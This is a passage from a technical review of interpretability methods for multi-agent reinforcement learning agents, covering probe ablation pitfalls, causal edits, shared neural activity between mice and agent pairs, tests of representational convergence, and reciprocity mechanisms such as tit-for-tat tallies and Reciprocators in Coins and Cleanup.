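An edit can fail because it misses the direction that the network reads, as Cao suggests. It can also fail because the network holds more than one copy of the variable. This is a particular problem when researchers try to remove a variable. The usual method deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ,

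where h is the hidden state and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the agent still performs well, it is tempting to conclude that it did not need the variable.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this does not follow. Suppose a network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. If later layers also read the second copy, behaviour does not change. If they read the first, performance collapses even though y is still in the hidden state. So neither result shows whether the network needs y.

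Jiang tested this on small networks with 128 numbers per layer. One of the tasks was parity, the odd-or-even count on which the Pavlov strategy depends. In one network, a probe for parity was 98.7 per cent accurate before the deletion, and a newly trained probe was 98.8 per cent accurate after it. On parity and a related task, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most about 5 per cent, which made it look as if the networks barely used the variable.

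Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe and deleted its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this removed 78 to 98 per cent of the network's performance above chance. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4 per cent, so the networks had depended on the variable all along.

Repeated removal is not conclusive either. In one of Jiang's training runs, deleting 23 directions stopped linear probes from reading parity, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may have stored parity in a nonlinear form. On a task that required tracking nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer reduced the networks' performance by 31 to 64 per cent, so a large drop there could come mostly from general damage. The same caution applies when researchers remove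 whole units, as some have done in agents that coordinate.

A negative result can still be informative if the same test succeeds elsewhere in the network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that removing probe directions from networks that solve Sudoku and mazes had little more effect than removing random ones. Changing the whole state had a much larger effect, so the probes had missed the directions that mattered most. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image networks that count objects, probes read the count well from parts of the final layer that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding parts changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. An experimenter who edits only where the probe scores best may therefore edit the wrong layer.

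### Why a successful edit can mislead

Any large enough change to a hidden state will change what a network does. Zhang added the probe's direction to one network's hidden state in increasing amounts and found that the network's predictions changed more and more, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses the variable, but didn't compare the probe's direction with random directions, which would very likely have had a growing effect too. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether they changed in the right way. For example, adding a direction for "the ball is further left" should make the network predict a ball further left.

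Comparing the edit with random edits of equal size rules out some of these false positives, but an edit in the probe's direction may still put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the natural state (r, 0) and the second from the natural state (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the centre.

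In Coins, for instance, "my partner steals" might nearly always occur together with "my score is low". An edit that changes only the first may produce an unfamiliar combination that training has not taught the agent how to respond to. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit pushed language models away from their natural states. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the researchers also constructed examples in which the edit activated a pathway the network does not normally use and still produced the behaviour the experimenter expected. Such a result would seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary play. Keeping edits small helps. Bush and colleagues' success rates fell when their edits were too strong, which they attribute to unnatural states.

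An edit can also change variables other than its target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits from 0 to 1 on completeness, meaning how fully they change the target, and on selectivity, here meaning how well they leave everything else alone. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 give only 0.45. Cao had this problem in Overcooked, where adding a direction for "dish" to an agent's 64-number hidden state lowered the team's score by 20 points. Cao could not tell what the edit had made the agent represent. The agent might have misjudged where a dish was or who was holding it, or the edit might just have made it play worse.

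In a game with other agents, the experimenter also has to let play continue after the edit. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models, points out that a changed action alters the history that later decisions depend on. Measuring only the next action would miss those consequences. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires a single edit to a recurrent network to produce the intended sequence of events, and to be distinguishable from no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. In Cao's corridors, an edit that means "my partner is going left" should make an agent hold back at the left-hand entrance if it is also going left, but should make little difference if it is going right.

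## Agents and mice that learn to coordinate, and whether separate learners converge

Cao's corridor agents had a reason to predict each other, but they shared one set of weights. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, UCLA neuroscientists Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents with separate networks, alongside pairs of mice. They trained the mice and the agents to act at nearly the same moment as a partner. When they removed selected units from the agents' networks, coordination broke down in different ways depending on which they removed.

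### Rewarding two players for good timing

In the animal experiment, a transparent divider separated two mice. Each had a port to poke with its nose and a water spout at the other end of the chamber. The mice got water only if they poked within a set time of each other, which the researchers shortened from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75. After training, 76 per cent of pairs succeeded more often than chance. The mice learned to wait near the port for a late partner, and they did worse when an opaque divider hid the partner.

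The researchers recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in social decisions, and found that some tracked how far the partner was from its port. With the opaque divider in place, the share of neurons that did so fell by 76 per cent, while the share tracking the mouse's own position fell by 23 per cent. Silencing the region for one second before a poke made success less likely, but silencing it just after a poke had no effect on later trials. Because this silenced many kinds of neurons at once, it does not show that the mice relied on those tracking the partner. The artificial agents allowed a more selective test.

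The agents moved on an 8-by-8 grid with a barrier down the middle. Each side had a poke square and a water square, and both moved to new random places after every success, so an agent could not rely on a fixed route or rhythm. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, which produced a policy and a value estimate. The network received the coordinates of both agents, both poke squares and the agent's own water square.

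Training had two phases of equal length. In the non-cooperative phase, an agent earned reward by poking and then drinking, whatever its partner did. In the cooperative phase, the two agents had to poke within two time steps of each other, and the reward was

reward = 4 × correct trials − 0.5 × misses − 0.1 × other steps.

An agent earns 4 points for a correct trial, 2 for the poke and 2 for the drink. If it completes ten correct trials in a 200-step episode and pokes alone four times, it loses 2 points for the lone pokes and 17.6 for the other 176 steps, so it scores 40 − 2 − 17.6 = 20.4.

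This task is a coordination problem, not a social dilemma, because both agents benefit from the same pair of pokes. An agent loses half a point if it pokes alone, so it has some reason to be wary of an unreliable partner, but it gains nothing by exploiting a reliable one. The task doesn't require an agent to track whether its partner has cooperated in the past.

Jiang and colleagues trained 20 agents in ten pairs. The two agents in a pair learned together, so there were ten independent training runs. Like the mice, the agents learned to wait, pausing or stepping back when the partner was further from its port. When the researchers hid the partner's location from trained agents, success fell in the cooperative task but not in the non-cooperative one. Agents that trained without ever seeing their partner learned to drink but not to coordinate.

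### Variance that only the partner explains

The input includes the partner's coordinates, so a probe could probably read them from almost any network, trained or not. Jiang and colleagues instead measured how much of a network's activity the partner's position explains. They fitted a regression that predicts the units' activity from both agents' positions, then refitted it after shifting the partner's positions in time so that they no longer matched the activity. The drop in explained variance is the share that only the partner's position explains. For example, if explained variance falls from 50 per cent to 42, that share is 8 per cent. This share excludes anything that the agent's own position explains equally well, which matters because two well-coordinated agents tend to be at similar distances from their ports.

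The partner-only share was higher in the cooperative phase than in the non-cooperative phase, and the corresponding share for the agent's own position was lower. The input was the same in both phases, so the networks must have changed how they used it. However, the cooperative phase came later in the same agents' training, so some of the change may have come from longer training rather than from having to cooperate. Comparing them with agents that poked alone in both phases would separate the two effects.

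### Removing "hold" and "proceed" units

Jiang and colleagues looked for units whose activity matched whether an agent close to its poke square should hold back or proceed. "Hold" units were more active when the agent was near its square and its partner was far from its own square, and "proceed" units were more active when both were near. Both kinds were more common in the cooperative phase. The researchers then zeroed up to 40 of the most strongly correlated units and let the agents play.

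| Units removed | Total pokes | Misses | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proceed** | fell by 73 per cent | did not rise | fell |
| **Hold** | changed little | rose | fell |
| **Random** | changed little | changed little | changed little |

Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed enough to match the variance of the hold or proceed units, so the amount of activity lost does not explain the difference.

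The result for hold units is more informative than the result for proceed units. Without hold units, the agents poked about as often as before but at the wrong times, as expected if they could no longer take their partner's distance into account. Proceed units are active when the agent approaches its own square, so removing them may just stop it from poking. Removing proceed units while an agent plays the non-cooperative task would help settle this, because units that matter only for coordination should not be needed there.

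The random units are also a lenient control, because the researchers drew them from units with no significant relation to the task. A stricter control would remove units that track only the agent's own distance. If that also raised misses without reducing pokes, the hold units would have no special connection to the partner.

Even on the most favourable reading, these agents use a simple variable. Whether to hold or proceed depends on where both agents are now, which the input includes at every step, so the agent doesn't need to remember how its partner has behaved or estimate what the partner wants.

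### A value estimate that rises when the partner pokes

In the cooperative phase, an agent's value estimate rose when its partner poked, whereas in the non-cooperative phase it stayed flat. The value estimate is a prediction of the agent's own reward, so this rise need not reflect concern for the partner. In the cooperative phase, a partner's poke gives the agent two steps in which to complete a correct trial, so the estimate should rise only if the agent is close enough to reach its own square in time. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found a large rise when the agent was one or two steps away, but when it was further away the response was indistinguishable from that in the non-cooperative phase.

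A variable that tracked the partner's reward would follow the same pattern, because the partner is rewarded for the same pair of pokes. The task therefore cannot distinguish a variable for the partner's welfare from an ordinary value estimate, which is present by design.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers did separate the two agents' interests by giving one agent random rewards unrelated to its actions and leaving its partner's rewards unchanged. The randomly rewarded agent could have helped its partner by poking at the right time, but the pairs never learned to coordinate, as one would expect of agents that learn only from their own reward. Similarly, when one mouse in a trained pair had already drunk its fill, it poked much less, and both mice missed out on rewards.

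### Activity shared between two networks

Researchers can also study interaction by looking for activity that rises and falls together in two networks. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, did this with mice and with pairs of agents. They divided each individual's activity into a shared subspace, which varies with the partner's activity, and a unique subspace, which does not.

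Suppose X and Y are tables of activity from the two networks, with a row for each moment and a column for each unit, and suppose every column has an average of zero. The product

C = XᵀY

has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network, and the entry is large if the two units tend to rise and fall together. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that have the greatest possible covariance. These two sets of weights are the first shared dimension. The next is the best pair at right angles to the first, and so on.

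Some covariance will arise by chance, because activity changes slowly and any two slow signals can drift together. Zhang and colleagues therefore shifted one individual's activity in time by thousands of random amounts and recomputed the dimensions each time. They counted a dimension as shared only if both its covariance and its correlation exceeded 97.5 per cent of the values from the shifted data.

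Their main pair of agents played a chasing game on a 10-by-10 grid. An explorer earned reward by visiting new squares, and a chaser earned it mainly by colliding with the explorer. Each agent could see its partner only within a 7-by-7 window. The researchers trained ten pairs and, for comparison, non-social agents that received no reward for collisions and did not see each other. The chasing pairs had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social pairs.

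Zhang and colleagues tested whether the shared dimensions mattered by deleting the top ten from the chaser's hidden state at every step, as researchers do with a probe's direction. The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed further away. Deleting 25 random directions that accounted for about as much variance had no significant effect.

### Whether the sharing itself matters

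The chaser clearly uses something in those ten dimensions, but it is less clear that it matters whether the explorer shares them. The two networks are connected only through the game, which requires both to represent some of the same facts. If the explorer is two squares to the chaser's left, the chaser must represent this to give chase and the explorer must represent it to get away, so activity in both networks follows the distance between the two agents. Deleting the shared dimensions from the chaser removes its information about where the explorer is, and without that information it will chase badly.

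When Zhang and colleagues gave non-social agents a view of each other, or of the whole grid, the agents still had almost no shared dimensions, so common input alone is not enough to produce them. But non-social agents have no use for their partner's location and may ignore it, so shared dimensions could still appear whenever two networks use the same fact. The researchers also found that identical actions did not explain the shared dimensions. In a chase, though, the actions are usually complementary. One agent approaches while the other retreats, which links their activity even if they never make the same move.

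The mouse data are better on this point. Only 9 per cent of the variance in the mice's movements was coordinated between the two animals. The partner's uncoordinated movements accounted for 20 per cent of the shared activity that behaviour could explain. So the shared subspace in mice does not come only from the two animals moving in step, although it may still come from both brains tracking what each animal does.

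Research on monkeys fits this explanation. In *Interbrain cortical synchronization encodes multiple aspects of social interactions in monkey pairs*, one monkey rode a robotic wheelchair while another sat still and watched. How strongly their brains synchronised depended on the wheelchair's motion, the distance between the monkeys and the rider's distance from a food reward. Two brains both following the wheelchair would produce much the same result.

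A scripted explorer would test this directly. It has no network, so the chaser has no activity to share with it. If the chaser pursues it just as well, and deleting the same ten dimensions impairs the pursuit just as much, then the dimensions matter because of what they represent, not because a partner has matching ones. Until someone runs such a test, the public claims go well beyond the evidence. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* presents the deletion experiment as direct evidence that synchronised patterns drive social interaction. In it, Weizhe Hong, who led the research, suggests that the team has found a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information.

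Zhang and colleagues found shared dimensions both in the chase, which is competitive, and in a task that rewarded both agents for making contact, so shared dimensions are not a sign of cooperation either. They also found them in Coins and in a Melting Pot game in which one agent gathers food and the other tries to catch it.

The same difficulty arises with language models. In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play characters in conversations and fitted a linear map to predict one model's hidden state from the other's. The map predicted much worse when one model only read the conversation, or when they paired hidden states from different turns. The researchers interpret this drop as evidence of real social engagement. But they did not instruct the reading model to reply, so it had no reply to prepare. Two models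 may have similar hidden states simply because each is about to speak in the same conversation.

### Would separate learners arrive at the same variable?

The comparisons so far have been between partners in the same game at the same moment. Convergence, by contrast, would mean that agents trained separately, and perhaps never paired with each other, came to represent the same thing about their partners.

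According to the alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same world will arrive at much the same high-level concepts, because some summaries are useful to almost any learner. For instance, temperature captures most of what matters about a gas to anything outside it, whatever the individual molecules are doing. In a repeated game, "this partner returns cooperation" could be such a summary, because it reduces a long history to one fact with many consequences.

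Testing for convergence is hard because the numbering of a network's units is arbitrary. Unit 17 in one agent has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so a probe trained on one agent will usually fail on the other even if both represent the same variable equally well. Researchers have three main ways to deal with this problem.

**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) compares the activity of two agents' networks when both agents see the same series of situations. It finds a weighted sum of each network's units such that the two sums are as correlated as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. CCA resembles the method for finding shared dimensions, but it maximises correlation instead of covariance, so it can pick out a signal that makes up only a tiny part of either network's activity.

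CCA also finds agreement in noise if there are too few situations. With two networks of 256 units and 512 situations or fewer, at least one correlation will be exactly 1 even if the activity is random, because there are enough weights to force a match. Researchers therefore usually reduce each network's activity to a few main directions before running CCA, and use many more situations than directions.

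**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares how each network groups situations. If one network has similar hidden states in situations 3 and 8 and very different ones in situations 3 and 20, CKA measures whether the other network does too. With X and Y as before, but now from separately trained agents in the same situations, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

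High-variance signals dominate the CKA score, so it can miss differences in a social variable that has little variance. Suppose two agents each have two units. The first unit tracks the agent's own position and has a variance of 0.9. The second has a variance of 0.1. In one agent it records whether the partner has defected, and in the other it tracks something unrelated. The CKA score is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, even though only one agent represents the partner's defection. CCA would give correlations of 1 and 0, which shows the mismatch.

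**Transferring a probe** is the most direct method, because it tests one chosen variable. A researcher trains a probe for theft on agent A in Coins, fits a linear map that converts agent B's hidden states into A's, and applies A's probe to the converted states. If the map can be any linear function, success shows only that theft is linearly decodable from B, because a linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on B. To learn more, the researcher has to restrict the map, for instance to a rotation or to a few main directions in each network.

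All three methods need a ceiling and a floor. Comparing an agent with itself on two different sets of games gives the ceiling. The floor can come from pairing situations at random or from comparing untrained networks on the same input. Trained agents have converged only if they are more alike than untrained ones.

### A worked case from motor cortex

Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, applied such methods to animals reaching for targets. The task was not social, but the same design can be used for social tasks. They reduced recordings from the motor cortex of three monkeys to ten main directions each and aligned them with CCA. Activity in different monkeys was almost as similar as activity in two sets of trials from the same monkey, and far more similar than when the researchers aligned randomly chosen stretches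 of behaviour. After alignment, a decoder trained on one monkey predicted another monkey's hand movements nearly as well as a decoder trained on that second monkey, but without alignment it predicted them poorly.

The similarity depended on the animals behaving in the same way. In a freer task, the researchers first had to match individual reaches by starting point, duration and direction, and shuffling the matches made the neural activity less similar. Mice, whose movements varied more, also showed less similarity between individuals. Activity was less similar when one monkey performed two related tasks than when two monkeys performed the same task.

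But learners can behave the same way with different internal activity. Safaie and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce the monkeys' reaches and penalised some of them for resembling the others internally. The penalised networks reached just as well, with clearly different activity. This shows that different internal solutions are possible, but not that ordinary training would find them, since it took a penalty to produce them here.

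### Why runs must be matched on behaviour first

Matching matters more in games with several players, because separate training runs can settle on different equilibria, meaning stable combinations of strategies. Suppose one pair of agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learns grim trigger and another learns Pavlov. Both pairs behave identically, cooperating in every round, but their agents store different information. A grim trigger agent's bit records whether its partner has ever defected, while a Pavlov agent's bit records whether its partner has defected an odd or even number of times. Against a partner that tosses a coin each round, the first bit soon stops changing while the second keeps flipping, so a probe for one would be useless for the other. This mismatch would arise because the agents had learned strategies that need different information, so it would not show that they had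 failed to converge on a natural concept.

These two strategies respond differently only after a partner's second defection, so the researcher has to include partners that defect repeatedly. The researcher should then compare hidden states only between agents that respond alike. Feeding both networks the same recorded games is convenient, but a recording may contain moves that one agent would never have made, which may produce a hidden state unlike any it reaches in its own play.

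Comparisons between separately trained agents also need to match their roles. In the chasing game, the chaser's network represented its partner more strongly than the explorer's did, although the two had the same architecture and trained in the same games. Agents' habits can have a similar effect. In Matiisen and colleagues' experiment, one agent nearly always took the same landmark. Two such agents from different runs might track different things if they favoured different landmarks.

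Matching agents by behaviour creates its own problem, however. If two agents respond alike to every history, both must represent whatever those responses depend on. Two networks that play tit-for-tat must both distinguish a partner that has just cooperated from one that has just defected. Finding this distinction in both is therefore very weak evidence that the concept is natural, because tit-for-tat requires it. Stronger evidence would be a distinction that separately trained agents share even though their behaviour does not require it. For example, both might separate a partner that has cooperated for fifty rounds from one that has only just stopped defecting, while treating the two alike.

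### What the existing evidence supports

Jiang and colleagues found hold and proceed units across their ten training runs, so the result does not depend on one unusual agent. But they counted these units within each agent, which shows that the agents had the same kinds of unit, not that their hidden states would align. Cooperation also did not carry over to new partners reliably enough without more training, so the researchers added a stage in which agents trained with a pool of other agents. Afterwards, the agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. Their behaviour had become compatible, but agents that have trained with one another are no longer independent runs.

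With three types of recurrent network, Zhang and colleagues found that each pair of agents had some shared dimensions, which could represent different things in different games. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation on the same line of research, describes agents whose networks had two attention heads, parts that learn which pieces of the input to use. One head came to specialise in the partner and the other in the surroundings, without being assigned those roles. These agents performed better in unfamiliar social situations than agents with one head or with a standard image-processing network. A single head cannot divide the work in this way, so whether a network keeps information about its partner separate depends partly on its design.

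Allchin's edits worked in some training runs and not in others, which suggests that separate learners can share a decodable variable but differ in whether they use it.

The most ambitious comparison is between agents and mice. In UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, Hong says that both independently developed similar strategies and neural representations, and takes this to suggest principles of cooperation shared by brains and machines. The similarity is real at the level the researchers measured, but they built the agents' task to copy the mice's and looked for the same two decisions in both. An animal or agent that has to act at the same time as its partner needs to know where the partner is, and the agents that could not see their partner never learned to coordinate. A mouse and a network that both solve the task will therefore both represent the partner's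 position, however different they are otherwise.

Learners can also converge because they were built alike. Safaie and colleagues attribute the similarity between their monkeys to the brain development that members of a species share. Agents with the same architecture and training algorithm also share an origin, so agreement between them may reflect their design more than their environment. Evidence that a concept is natural to any learner would have to come from agents that differ in architecture, algorithm and preferably reward.

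Failure to converge would also be hard to interpret. An agent whose partners always cooperate has no reason to represent trustworthiness, so the absence of that representation would not count against the hypothesis. A fair test would train several kinds of agent with the same mix of partners that reciprocate and partners that do not. Researchers would then select agents that respond alike and check whether a probe for "this partner reciprocates" transfers between them through a restricted map better than it does between untrained networks. They would also have to edit the representation the probe finds in each agent to check that all of the agents use it.

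## Reciprocating agents in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Some agents reciprocate because their designers gave them a variable that tracks how a partner has behaved. These agents could help calibrate probes, since researchers already know which variable to look for. But a probe on the policy's hidden state could miss the variable if it is stored in a counter outside the agent's networks or used only to compute the training reward.

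### Counters outside the network

Lerer and Peysakhovich built their version of tit-for-tat from two trained policies. In Coins, agents trained on their own reward learned to take every coin, and agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour. A hand-written rule switches between the two policies during a game. After each move by the partner, it computes a debit:

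debit = Q(the partner's move) − Q(the move a cooperator would have made),

where Q is the reward the partner can expect after that move if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the debit by simulation. It plays many copies of the game forward from the current position, half starting with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and compares the partner's average reward in the two halves.

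The agent adds each debit to a running tally and cooperates while the tally is below a threshold. Once the tally passes the threshold, the agent runs further simulations to find how many turns of defection would reduce the partner's reward by more than the partner gained. It defects for that long, resets the tally to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. If the threshold is 2.5 and each theft adds 1, for example, the agent starts defecting after the third theft.

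When two of these agents played Coins together, each scored 63, nearly as much as the 68 that unconditional cooperators scored with each other. Against a defector, the agent earned 16 points less than it would have by defecting too, while an unconditional cooperator earned 58 less. Partners earned 33 points more by cooperating with the agent than by defecting. Selfish learners learned to cooperate when they trained against the agent, but learned to exploit their partner when it cooperated unconditionally.

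Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a form of grim trigger that defected permanently once the partner's action differed from the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. It scored 2 against itself, no better than constant defection, because a cooperator can often reach its coin by several routes and the rule treated every unexpected step as a defection. The tally avoids this mistake by counting the partner's gains rather than its actions. Because the tally records the partner's conduct in units of the partner's reward, detecting it with a probe might look like evidence of a welfare variable.

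This agent needs access to its partner's rewards, and it needs policies for both players before the game starts. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. The new agent learns the value of each combination of actions to itself, along with a recurrent model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. It estimates an action's value to the partner by applying its own value function with the players' places swapped. Its cooperative policy adds this estimate to the agent's own value, and its defecting policy subtracts it.

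The agent switches between the two policies using a tally G, which it updates after every move:

G = max(0, G + expected value − actual value).

The actual value is what the partner's action is worth to the agent. The expected value is what the agent would get, on average, if the partner acted as the agent's own cooperative policy would in the partner's position. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and resets G to zero. G counts the agent's own losses, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's tally counts the partner's gains, so a partner that harms the agent without profiting would raise G but not their tally.

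Morri and colleagues paired the agent with an ordinary PPO learner, with both learning at once. In the prisoner's dilemma the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 per round, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. Without the switching rule, the cooperative policy earned only 0.7 while its PPO partner took 3.7. The results were much less clear in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid:

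| Pair in CleanUp-Lite | Joint reward (mean and spread over five runs) |
|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 14 ± 5 |
| PPO with the cooperative policy alone | 18 ± 5 |
| PPO with the switching agent | 16 ± 2 |

The ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that reciprocity helped. Morri and colleagues suggest that this game is mainly a coordination problem, in which punishing a partner also stops it from cleaning.

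### Reciprocity written into the reward

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learn only from their own reward. "Imitators" receive an extra reward for being as nice as the innovator. The niceness of a single action is

n = Q − V,

where V is the future reward the imitator expects before taking the innovator's action into account, and Q is what it expects once it does. A separate network learns both quantities. The niceness of a player's behaviour up to now, N, is the sum of these values, with older actions discounted by a factor γ for each step that has passed. The imitator's extra reward is

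−(N of imitator − N of innovator)².

In a simpler variant for Coins, Eccles and colleagues set the values by hand, at −1 for each theft and 0 for everything else. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the innovator stole a coin five steps ago. The innovator's niceness is −0.9⁵, or about −0.59. An imitator that has stolen nothing has a niceness of 0 and pays a penalty of 0.35. If it now steals a coin, its niceness falls to −1 and the penalty falls to 0.17. The imitator therefore has an incentive to retaliate, which weakens as more time passes since the theft.

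In Coins, the learned niceness network correctly distinguished thefts from other actions. Over 100 episodes, it gave thefts an average value of −0.35 and all other actions values close to zero. The victim of a theft loses 2 points, much more than 0.35, but the network also gave negative values to steps towards the victim's coin, so it had presumably accounted for most of the loss before the innovator reached the coin.

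In Cleanup and Harvest, groups of one innovator and four imitators earned more than groups of selfish agents. Selfish agents in Harvest stripped the field so early that they picked the average apple a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway through for a steady harvest. Copies of a cooperative innovator from Cleanup soon stopped contributing when they kept learning without imitators. In Coins, however, the imitators never reached the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent.

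Eccles and colleagues tested whether imitators were responding to the innovator by training another network to predict every agent's actions in Cleanup and measuring how much it relied on each link between agents. The link from innovator to imitator had a strength of 0.97 with hand-set niceness and 0.35 with learned niceness, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. This is evidence about behaviour, since the predicting network was not given the imitators' hidden states. A strong link also doesn't require imitators to keep a record of the innovator's past behaviour. In a typical episode, the innovator set off to clean the river and the imitators joined it, which an agent could do just by watching where the innovator was going.

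Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, introduced "Reciprocators", which receive a bonus for repaying the effects of a partner's actions. One player's influence on another is the change in the second player's expected reward caused by the first player's action, compared with what the first player usually does. A Reciprocator's balance with its partner changes at each step:

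new balance = old balance + partner's influence on agent − agent's influence on partner,

bonus = old balance × agent's influence on partner.

Suppose a partner's theft lowers the agent's expected reward by 2, so the balance goes from 0 to −2. If the agent then lowers the partner's expected reward by 2, its bonus is (−2) × (−2) = 4, and subtracting its effect on the partner returns the balance to −2 − (−2) = 0. If it instead raised the partner's expected reward by 1, its bonus would be −2. Without the subtraction, the agent could keep earning bonuses for retaliating against a single theft.

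Two Reciprocators in Coins earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for an earlier method in which each agent models how the other learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two Reciprocators averaged −1.06, compared with −1.98 for two ordinary learners. A Reciprocator also got an ordinary learner to cooperate when the two were paired.

Because influence is measured against a player's usual behaviour, the balance is not a count of good and bad deeds. A partner that always steals has little influence once the agent's estimates have caught up with it, and the same is true of a partner that never steals. A probe for the number of past thefts could therefore fail on a Reciprocator that tracks its balance perfectly. In Zhou and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, an ordinary learner's influence fell towards zero once it had become predictable, the bonus faded, and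 the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The learner then defected more, which restored the bonus, and the cycle repeated.

### Positive and negative controls

When a probe doesn't find a variable in an agent, either the agent doesn't represent it or the method is too weak to detect it. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher runs the same method on a positive control, a network that certainly contains the variable. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the agent is not evidence that the agent lacks the variable.

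None of the agents above can serve as a positive control without further work. Lerer and Peysakhovich's tally definitely exists and governs behaviour, but it is outside the policy networks, so finding nothing when probing their hidden states would be the correct result. For imitators and Reciprocators, the variable shapes the reward during training, but it is not known whether the hidden state comes to represent it. There is some reason to expect this, because both kinds of agent learn a value estimate of their total reward, including the extra part, and predicting that part well requires some trace of the niceness gap or the balance. But the Reciprocators' value networks receive an input that their policy networks do not, so the trace might exist only in the value networks, which don't choose actions.

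To turn the tally rule into a proper positive control, a researcher could train a recurrent network to imitate the whole agent from pictures of the game. If the network punishes at the right times against new partners, it must be keeping something equivalent to the tally. It would be easier to give the network the tally as an input, which guarantees that the tally is present but also makes it much simpler to find.

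| Network | Record of past thefts | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tally supplied as input** | certain | whether the probe and the edit work at all |
| **Imitates the tally agent from pictures** | present if it punishes at the right times | whether they work on a record the network built itself |
| **Trained without memory** | only what the current picture shows | how much a probe can read from the picture |
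| **Recurrent but untrained** | whatever random weights carry forward | how much comes without learning |

The tally is particularly suitable for probing because, unlike tit-for-tat's single bit, it can change without changing the agent's next action. With a threshold of 2.5, the agent cooperates at a tally of 1 or 2, but it will punish after two more thefts at 1 and after one more at 2. Adding 1 to a tally of 1 should therefore bring punishment one theft sooner without affecting current play. If the edit makes the agent defect at once, it has changed something else. The labels must also account for the reset, because the tally is zero while the agent is defecting as punishment.

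Agents without memory serve as negative controls. They cannot remember a theft, so a probe that decodes one from such an agent must be using traces in the current picture. Khan and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that the current state in Coins often indicates past actions, enough for one agent to influence how another learns without using any history. Lerer and Peysakhovich had earlier held that the picture contains no information about past behaviour. For example, a coin lying untouched beside a partner that is walking away suggests that the partner has just chosen not to take it. A probe on the memoryless agent may therefore score well above chance, and a probe on the recurrent agent has to beat that score.

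### Policies that act through named concepts

Researchers can also settle where a variable is by forcing the agent to act through it. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, did this with concept bottleneck policies, which are networks in two parts. The first part takes the observation and estimates a list of named concepts, such as each player's position and the direction it is facing. The second part receives only those estimates and chooses the action. Training minimises

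total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × error in the concepts,

where the simulator supplies the correct value of each concept and λ sets how much their accuracy counts. An experimenter can then overwrite a single estimate and watch what happens to play, with no need to search for a direction in the hidden state.

Grupen trained these policies in three Melting Pot games: a cooking game, capture the flag and Clean Up, the suite's version of Cleanup. In one layout of the cooking game, some pairs divided the work and others worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen. Overwriting all of the agents' estimates about their teammates caused reward to collapse for a pair that divided the work, but not for a pair that worked separately. This shows that only the first pair used information about the partner, although both pairs could do the task.

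Grupen then overwrote the concepts one at a time. The coordinating agents depended almost entirely on which way the teammate was facing. The effect persisted when the substituted direction was one the teammate often faced, so unfamiliar inputs do not explain it. After retraining without that concept, agents relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup. The variable the interventions uncovered therefore depended on which concepts Grupen had listed.

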